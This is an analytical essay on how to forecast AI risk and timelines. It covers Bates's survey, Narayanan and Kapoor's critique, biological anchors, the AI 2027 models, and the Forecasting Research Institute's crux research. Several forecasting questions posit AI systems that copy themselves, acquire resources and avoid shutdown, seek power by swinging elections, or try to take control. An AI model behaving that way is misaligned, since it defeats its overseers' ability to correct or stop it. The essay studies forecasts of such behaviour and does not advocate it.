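*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Bates, concludes that people have overestimated the risk because they ignored their uncertainty about each step. Bates, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He assumed that someone builds AGI and asked about five steps similar to Carlsmith's, plus a step to exclude cases where people deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task. The product of the average answers was 18.7%. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

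He then had a computer choose one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiply the six answers together. After 5,000 rounds, about half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Low results were common because a single low answer makes the whole product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, even if the sixth answer is 100%.

Bates got his headline estimate of about 1.6% by converting the results to odds and taking their geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Critics replied that this is the wrong average for someone who wants to know the risk. Suppose a medical procedure is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 49% risk of death. A patient should treat the risk as 25%, the ordinary average, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

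The critics are right if the results describe possible levels of risk, which is how Bates interprets them. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average, which is more than 1.6%. Bates put the ordinary average at "perhaps around 15%", while one critic calculated 9.65%. Uncertainty about the steps does not lower this average by itself, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the computer draws each answer independently.

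The case for the geometric mean is stronger when several people forecast the same event, and Bates did start from people's forecasts. But his method mixes different people's answers to different questions. Suppose one respondent says 90% to all six questions and another says 40% to all six. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 53% and 0.4%. A typical random mixture takes three answers from each and gives 4.7%, which neither of them believes. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers to different questions are correlated.

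He cared more about the range than about any average, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies. He recommended spending more on research into which one we live in, especially into whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take control. That advice is sensible even if the 1.6% figure is wrong. But the range measures how much 42 people disagreed, and the true risk could lie outside it if they made the same mistake.

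### Delaying the overall judgment

The official can use both A's overall intuition and the product of A's figures. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the Mediating Assessments Protocol to combine intuition with separate assessments in business decisions. The people making a decision first agree on which parts to assess. They score each part separately, on its own evidence, and only then make an overall judgment. They can use intuition in that judgment, but delaying it makes it harder for a strong first impression to influence every score.

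For the question about 2036, she could ask A and B to give a probability for each of three questions. Will AI systems be able to do every kind of task in AI research? If so, will at least one company have enough computing power to run all its research that way? If both are true, will such a company actually stop involving people in its research? They would write down their answers and reasons without seeing each other's, and only then give an overall probability.

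Suppose A answers 95%, 95% and 70%. The product is 63%, so A has to explain why the overall figure should still be 90%. Perhaps A had never considered that companies might keep people involved by choice. B's 1% can be checked the same way, because three answers above 22% multiply to more than 1%. If B answers 50%, 60% and 40%, the product is 12%. B may still believe 1%, but should then be able to name a missing step or say which of the three answers was too high.

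## Do explicit models only restate the modeller's intuitions?

B's three answers in the last example multiplied to 12%, far above the 1% that B started with. B could lower each answer to about 22% so that they multiply to about 1%, and nobody who saw only the final figures could tell that B had adjusted them. The same worry applies to any explicit model, meaning a written set of assumptions and steps from which someone else can recalculate a forecast.

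In the subtitle of their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They want governments to ask the same of anyone who estimates the probability of human extinction from AI, because a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine.

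### Three ways to justify a probability

Forecasters can argue from past cases, deduce a probability from a theory, or ask people to trust their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three approaches fail for extinction from AI. They think arguing from past cases fails because there is no usable reference class.

Deduction works well for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. They can then use physics and nuclear test data to estimate roughly how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Some forecasters assume that an AI system would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find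 this assumption much shakier than the asteroid physics, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another about extinction risks. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds. The participants' written reasons contained stories rather than quantitative models. In one story, an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

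### Can a track record reveal inflated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little a forecaster's excellent record on other questions would prove. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better average Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, each would need about a hundred million.

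So many forecasts are needed because G's habit rarely matters. If G's floor is ε, only a share ε of events fall below it. On those events, F's average advantage is proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score, so across all events it is proportional to ε² and ε³ respectively. Random variation in scores on ordinary events is much larger than these differences, and its average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. With a floor of 0.01, these are 10<sup>8</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup>.

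The problem is easier than this comparison suggests, because it leaves out useful information. If F and G forecast the same events, luck affects their scores equally on everything above 1%, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. Looking only at G's lowest forecasts is quicker still. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. Researchers could therefore detect a general tendency to inflate rare risks, but not a forecaster who inflates only the risk of extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for the forecasts they care about most.

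They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million will score best by reporting the average, about 0.5%. This isn't really a bias, because the official also needs the average, as did the patient whose risk of death was either 1% or 49%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion about who becomes a forecaster is harder to dismiss. People who find AI frightening are more likely to study its risks, and then spend their time with others who feel the same. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find those less persuasive and put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

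### Guessed inputs, convenient structure and borrowed authority

The word "laundered" covers several complaints. The inputs to a model may be guesses. The modeller may have picked a structure because it gave the expected answer. Or people may give the result more authority than it deserves, however good the model is. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve "optimist" for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

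A model can have one of these faults without the others, so it helps to look at real models. Models of AI timelines, which estimate when AI will reach some milestone, are an easier case than models of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think milestones are worth forecasting if people define the outcome clearly.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. She started from the computation a human brain performs and worked out how much it might take to train a machine to match the brain. Her possible figures, or anchors, ranged from about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, roughly what a brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10<sup>41</sup>, her estimate for the whole of evolution. She gave most weight to figures in between, for training a neural network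 of about the brain's size. She then forecast how fast hardware would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much a developer would be willing to spend. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives her median as 2050.

The highest anchor is 10<sup>17</sup> times the lowest, so the answer depended heavily on how she weighted them, and she had no way to measure the right weights. Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, arguing that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that knowing how much the brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much AI needs. He also pointed out that 2050 was 30 years away, which is where AI forecasts have tended to fall regardless of method.

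One of his examples was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on the brain's computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Moravec changed the date to 2040 in 1999, and that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict the late 2020s. They think the method's record is surprisingly good compared with what most people probably expected at the time. It seems too early to judge that record, since a forecast for the late 2020s can look good in 2026 and still be wrong.

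Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, partly because she now thought AI that could speed up AI research would be transformative enough, and because she had come to favour some of the anchors that require less computation. She was putting new judgments into the same model, as the critics would expect. Davidson's model of AI progress, which has the same brain-based starting point, is a more encouraging case. It originally gave 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, putting in the newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Measurements moved the date by about a decade, although the amount of computation that AGI requires was still a guess.

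### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives in 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that there were no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. A separate timelines model estimated when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do all of their best engineer's coding work faster and more cheaply.

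The team chose the date in the story before finishing the model, which served mostly as a check on that date. Kokotajlo has explained that they chose 2027 because it was his median at the time, based on general arguments and a crude early version of the calculation. Later modelling moved his median to 2028, but the team kept the story as it was because 2027 still seemed plausible.

The simpler of its two methods uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI system completes with a given rate of success. The forecasters started from 15 minutes at 80% success and assumed that the horizon would double in 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies.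 The doubling times add up to

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts.

If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 256 hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes and close to what one of the forecasters required, the curve gets there in about 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it takes about 45 months, only 15 months longer. With a constant doubling time, the same change would add more than 13 years. On this curve, how capable today's AI systems are hardly affects the answer. The 10% cut in each successive doubling time matters far more, and the forecasters had given no range of uncertainty for it.

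titotal found a different problem in the method that the forecasters preferred. It was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but the code never used the curve. It used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland said that the curve had informed their choices, and titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had left those dates out. Even so, a reader would have thought that the data played a larger part than they did.

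He also drew six curves that someone could defend as fits to METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The resulting dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. With only 11 data points, the choice of curve depended mostly on what the modeller already believed.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters accepted several of the criticisms. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved the median of the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters kept the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth has to accelerate at some point if such systems are possible. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon means anything,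 since it would describe a task that takes a person forever. Even if the forecasters are right, their argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or that 10% is the right rate.

The complaint about authority also has some force here. Nearly a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks. The site showed an accelerating curve passing through METR's data, and a co-author described a version of this graph as the scenario's prediction. But the model had not produced the curve. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, and later agreed that it did not represent the model well.

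### The updates of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. The new one put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. Kokotajlo still had a strong feeling that an automated coder was less than five years away. The group's later definition of an automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo wrote that the error was probably in his intuitions, and he mostly went with the model.

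*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) soon moved his median back from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's newer measurements suggested faster growth, so he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and now thought that an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which accounts for about six months of the change if each doubling takes a steady four months.

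Perhaps a third of the move came from an impression used as an input to the model. Kokotajlo disclosed this, so anyone who disagrees can put the three years back. If he had only said he felt more worried than in December, nobody could have separated the impression from the measurements.

By August the group had two more ways to estimate the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe one that needs only three inputs. If AI makes software engineers u times as fast today, u − 1 doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, then

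months until an automated coder = d × log<sub>2</sub>((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were 2 for u, 5 months for d and 20 for U, which give about 21 months. The table changes the present speed-up and keeps his other two guesses.

| Present speed-up | Basis for the figure | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's central guess | 21 | May 2028 |
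| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

Doubling d to 10 months would also push his date back to early 2030. Both inputs matter a great deal, but people can study them by comparing engineers who work with and without AI, then repeating the comparison later. That makes them much better inputs than a required time horizon, which nobody can measure until an automated coder exists. A commenter on the update made a more basic objection, that a tool that makes an engineer 20 times as fast may still be useless without the engineer, so a large speed-up does not show that a company could do without people.

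The third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement should not count for much, because the same people chose the inputs each time and all three methods feed into the same larger model.

### What people gain by writing a model down

A bad model can make people more confident without making them more accurate. For years, Paul Samuelson's economics textbook carried projections in which the Soviet economy overtook the American one, and readers would have been better off with no projection. The forecasters say that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone, but this isn't always true.

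The better defence of explicit models is that other people can find the mistakes in them. titotal had no special expertise in AI and worked in his spare time, but he could read the code. Sceptical forecasts can be checked in the same way. Kokotajlo recalls an analysis in which Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, put the median cost of running transformative AI at 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above the cost of running GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought this was far too high and could say exactly where they disagreed.

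Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it closely enough to find its flaws. *The practical value of flawed models* defends the usefulness of such models, and its writer had experimented with the code before titotal's critique came out. The writer distrusted the accelerating curve and set its probability to about zero, but missed many of the other problems.

Stating a probability helps even without a model behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but readers will take "negligible" to mean very different things. Contradictions are also easier to spot in numbers. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will soon help someone shut down a national power grid, and says this would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures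 are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. The contradiction would have been harder to notice if she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying".

Guessed inputs are the least serious of the complaints, since every forecast contains guesses and they are at least listed in an explicit model, though that doesn't make the numbers accurate. A convenient structure does more damage because readers are less likely to question it. The official therefore needs ways to tell whether a model adds anything to what its author already believed.

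### Testing for restatement

One test is whether the modellers fixed their inputs before they saw the result. For the August update, Lifland and colleagues say they did their best not to look at the results first, though Lifland saw those of the three-input model before he set his own inputs for the speed-up method. They admit they may still have leaned towards their existing views. The 2025 model does worse on this test because the team had a date before it had a finished model. Cotra chose her own weights and could see which dates each anchor implied.

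A sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time, shows which judgment most affects the result. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing a single input could move the December model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, a question titotal had raised about the first model. Anyone who uses the time-horizon version is largely restating an opinion about that input. Biological anchors has a similar weakness in the weights on its anchors.

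Kwa's own model has 8 inputs instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. Its median date for AI doing 99% of AI research and development is 2032. The date depends mainly on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly greater capability leads to more automated tasks. The split between labour and computing power made little difference, though one might expect it to matter. This suggests that the model did more than repeat what Kwa put in.

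Agreement between models would be stronger evidence if the teams had not seen each other's work. Neither family of timelines models really meets this condition. Davidson's later model uses the brain-based requirement from Cotra's. Kwa started from the AI Futures model and took his inputs from "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". He adds that checking his model against earlier years is probably not feasible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

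Kwa's model also shows how much a model's structure can determine in advance. To be cautious, Kwa assumed that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures model has the automation of coding follow a curve that levels off at 105%, so it can pass 100%. Neither assumption came from data. A claims that AI research will run with no human involvement, which on a strict reading is impossible in Kwa's model but possible in the AI Futures model.

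The AI Futures model does best on the test of whether a model has ever changed its author's mind. In December 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median against his own intuition and wrote down that he was doing so. This shows that the model did more than restate his intuition, but not that it was the better guide. The 2025 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's intuition was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth.

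The most useful test is to have people who disagree fill in the same model. For the 2025 model, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would require a time horizon of ten years and a fellow forecaster thought six weeks, but both expected one fairly soon. The official can run a better test by giving the three-input formula to B. Suppose B says that AI makes engineers only 10% faster today, that this gain doubles every year, and that companies would keep their engineers until AI made them 50 times as fast. These sceptical inputs still give an automated coder in mid-2035. To keep a 1% probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2036, B has to argue that the growth will stop well before then, or that companies with no need for human programmers would still need people to do research.

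## Which near-term predictions would separate rival long-run views?

A and B disagree about whether AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2036, but some events in the next few years should be more likely if A is right than if B is. The official can look for these events by treating each intuition as a hypothesis. She asks A and B what they expect to see soon if full automation will happen by then, what they expect if it won't, and how far each result would change their minds. They write down their answers before the results are known.

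### From an intuition to a prediction

The claim has to be precise enough for a stranger to judge. "No human involvement" might mean that, for six months at one leading company, AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments and act on the results, while people only approve the budget. A and B both need to accept this wording in advance, or the loser could dispute the result.

The official then needs a prediction she can check within a few years. Suppose she plans a trial for the end of 2028. AI systems will receive 50 research questions, each about a month's work for a skilled researcher, and will succeed if independent reviewers accept at least half of the answers. A gives success an 80% chance if AI research will be fully automated by 2036, and a 30% chance if it won't. B also says 80% if it will, but only 10% if it won't.

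| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research by 2036, today's estimate | 90% | 1% |
| Chance that the trial succeeds | 75% | 10.7% |
| Estimate for 2036 after a success | 96% | 7.5% |
| Estimate for 2036 after a failure | 72% | 0.2% |

A's chance of a success is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Of that, 0.72 comes from cases where A's claim is true, so after a success A should believe the claim with probability 0.72 / 0.75, or 96%. The bottom two rows show the planned changes of mind, and the official keeps a copy.

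The trial is useful because the predictions differ depending on whether the claim is true. If she had asked whether AI systems would write more code in 2028 than in 2026, A might have said 99% if the claim is true and 97% if it is false. A "yes" would raise A's confidence in the claim only from 90% to 90.2%. The trial also helps show whether A or B is the better forecaster, since A's overall probability of success is seven times B's, and B's overall probability of failure is about 3.6 times A's.

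One trial would narrow the gap between A and B only from 89 percentage points to about 88 after a success or 72 after a failure. Several trials could bring them much closer. If each gave the same probabilities as before for three independent trials, three failures should lower A from 90% to about 17%, and three successes should raise B from 1% to about 84%. Real trials would not be independent, because whatever makes AI systems fail one would probably make them fail the others, so the changes should be smaller.

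### Why an expected result should change little

A success would raise A's 90% estimate by 6 points, while a failure would lower it by 18. Success changes the estimate less because A already expects it. A 75% chance of gaining 6 points balances a 25% chance of losing 18. In general, a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who expects the news to make them more worried on average should already be more worried.

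This limits what a very confident person can expect to learn. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out that someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%, because those cases alone would bring their average future estimate above 0.1%. Similarly, B can give at most a 2% chance to any result that would raise B's estimate to 50%.

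### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues measure a near-term question's "value of information", or how useful its answer would be to a particular person. This depends on how much each possible answer would change the person's view and how likely the person thinks each answer is. A question about a shocking event may therefore score low if the person thinks the event almost certainly won't happen.

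They use logarithms, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. The value of information is the improvement that a person expects in their logarithmic score on the long-run question from learning the answer to the near-term one:

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − c) × H(p<sub>0</sub>)]

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

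Here p is the person's present probability of a catastrophe, and c is the chance they give the near-term event. They would move to p<sub>1</sub> if the event happened and to p<sub>0</sub> if it didn't. H measures uncertainty, which is zero at probabilities of 0% and 100% and greatest at 50%. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of the person's uncertainty, H(p), so dividing by H(p) gives the share of the most they could learn.

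Suppose a worried researcher and an unworried one consider whether, by 2030, evaluators will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Worried researcher | Unworried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, today's estimate | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance of the event | 50% | 10% |
| Catastrophe, if the event happens | 25% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 15% | 0.05% |

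The answer would move the worried researcher's estimate up or down by 5 points, and the unworried researcher's by less than half a point. But learning the answer has 1.6% of the maximum value for the worried researcher and 7.9% for the unworried one, because the unworried researcher has much less uncertainty to remove and their estimate could rise more than fivefold.

### Value of discrimination

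A question can be informative to both people without bringing them closer together. The two researchers are 19.9 points apart today. That gap will grow to 24.45 points if the event happens and shrink to 14.95 if it doesn't. The worried researcher thinks these outcomes are equally likely, so she expects a gap of 19.7 points. The unworried researcher gives the event only a 10% chance, so he expects a gap of 15.9.

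She expects her own estimate to stay at 20% on average and his to rise to 0.3%. He expects his own to stay at 0.1% on average and hers to fall to 16%. Neither is being stubborn, because a consistent person never expects new evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction.

To get a single figure, Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise probability for the event, the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 have a geometric mean of 1 to 3, or 25%, which gives an expected gap of about 17.3 points. They then measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. For two people with probabilities a and b, it is

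D = (a − b) × [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))]

This adds what each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's view, if the other is right. The value of discrimination is today's D minus the D they should expect once they know the answer:

value of discrimination = D<sub>now</sub> − [c × D<sub>event</sub> + (1 − c) × D<sub>no event</sub>]

where c is now the compromise probability. These formulas reproduce the figures in Rosenberg and colleagues' worked examples. For the invented pair, the question should remove about 17% of their disagreement. A positive value makes the question a convergent crux, and a negative value makes it a divergent crux, which should leave the two people further apart.

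Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a hypothetical, nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would put the risk at 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree only about whether the boom will happen, so learning whether it does should remove about 99% of their disagreement.

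### The Institute's adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Institute organised one because neither side in its 2022 tournament had persuaded the other, despite incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Critics suspected that the tournament participants had not engaged enough or had not understood one another.

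Rosenberg and colleagues therefore recruited 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. (Their later article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.) Eleven were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this group.

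The sceptics read the main arguments for worrying about AI and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions meant to take about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four fuller questions.

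The concerned group's median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited growing attention to AI from policymakers and the public as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

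In a closing survey, each side listed much the same arguments for the other side's view as the other side did, so misunderstanding is not a convincing explanation for the remaining gap. Still, some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people may need longer to absorb an argument than to summarise it.

### Which questions were informative

The table gives the groups' medians for some of the questions, all about events by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so the risks in a row don't necessarily average to the group's overall estimate. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

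| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
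| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

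For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the concerned group, those people were the alignment researchers, and the question was worth 2.4% of the maximum to its median member and nothing to the median sceptic. For the sceptics, they were superforecasters, and the question was worth 1.2%. Participants probably expected that anything able to persuade people who reason as they do would persuade them too, not that they would copy their peers.

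The next most informative questions for the concerned group were about war, dangerous capabilities and a theoretical solution to alignment. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody, and whether AI systems would seek power in practice, for example by swinging an election. These questions fit their arguments that killing everyone is difficult and that theory alone proves little.

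Several popular topics, including faster US growth, compulsory testing, and AI-written articles and apps, had no bearing on the median forecast of catastrophe in either group. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that 4% growth would resemble the 1990s. Different predictions alone don't make a question useful for separating long-run views. The groups gave compulsory testing probabilities of 80% and 10%, so the outcome will show which group understood US policy better, but neither median forecast of catastrophe depended on it.

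Forecasters may also expect to learn little from a question about an alarming event if they think the event is very unlikely. If AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

The most informative event for the concerned group was growth of more than 15% in the world economy in any year before 2070, which scored 8.9% of the maximum. It did not help bring the sides together. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

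### The best crux, and one that would backfire

The question about replication and avoiding shutdown was the strongest convergent crux. METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would judge the outcome. In either its quick or longer version, the question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

One example is the middle pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and would raise it to 0.22% if evaluators found these abilities. Yael put it at 22.9% and would raise it to 30.5% if they did and lower it to 19.4% if they didn't. Finding the abilities would therefore widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, while not finding them would narrow it to about 19. Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities and Yael gave 31.5%,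 which makes the compromise probability 22%.

Learning the answer to the question should therefore reduce their disagreement by 5.35% on the logarithmic scale. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the gap and report that it falls by about 1.2 points, to 21.5. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a fall of about 1.0 point. Most of the expected convergence comes from concerned people becoming slightly less worried if nothing happens.

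Some pairs would converge much more. One sceptic and one concerned participant could expect their disagreement to shrink by 23%. Other pairs would disagree more, because some concerned participants would find the discovery reassuring. It would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time and might prompt governments to act.

The question about alignment researchers was the strongest divergent crux. In its middle pair, Riley put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire put the risk at 0.0000001% and wouldn't change her estimate in either case. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the answer should increase the pair's disagreement by about 10%.

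### Conditional trees

Rosenberg and colleagues judged the collaboration's questions one at a time. They did not ask what participants would believe if several surprising events happened together, and such events are probably related. A conditional tree can cover such combinations. It starts with a near-term question, and each possible answer leads to a new question chosen because it would be informative if events had reached that point.

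In an invented example, the worried researcher's tree for her 20% starts with whether evaluators find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If they do, she might next ask whether governments impose effective safeguards within two years. If they don't, safeguards may matter less to her, and she might ask whether AI systems take over most AI research anyway.

| First result | Second result | Chance of this path | Catastrophe, given this path |
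|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the abilities | Effective safeguards | 20% | 10% |
| Evaluators find the abilities | No effective safeguards | 30% | 35% |
| Evaluators do not find them | AI does most AI research | 25% | 22% |
| Evaluators do not find them | People still do most of it | 25% | 8% |

The paths still average to 20%. The whole tree is worth about 7.9% of the maximum to her, compared with 1.6% for the first question. The safeguards question would have been easy to miss in a flat list, because its answer matters most if the abilities exist.

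In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute presented conditional trees as a way to generate informative forecasting questions. One of its projects uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree that is as informative as possible about AI risk, and the collaboration considered some of the cruxes those experts had proposed. A tree still relies on people's guesses about how they would react to events, and each new branch requires more of these guesses.

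Those guesses can be unstable. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about increasingly deadly AI incidents, their median estimate of the risk if the incidents happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a fuller version, it was 17%, below the 25% they had started with. One of them said 90% and another 6%. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the policy response. One reason to record how people expect to change their minds is so they can later compare those expectations with what they actually did.

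### Why did the best question close so little of the gap?

Nobody had applied these measures to AI forecasts before, so there is no standard for judging whether 5% is small. The period from mid-2023 to the end of 2030 is about a tenth of the time to 2100, so if information about the risk arrived at an even pace, removing 5% of the disagreement would be quite a good result for a single question.

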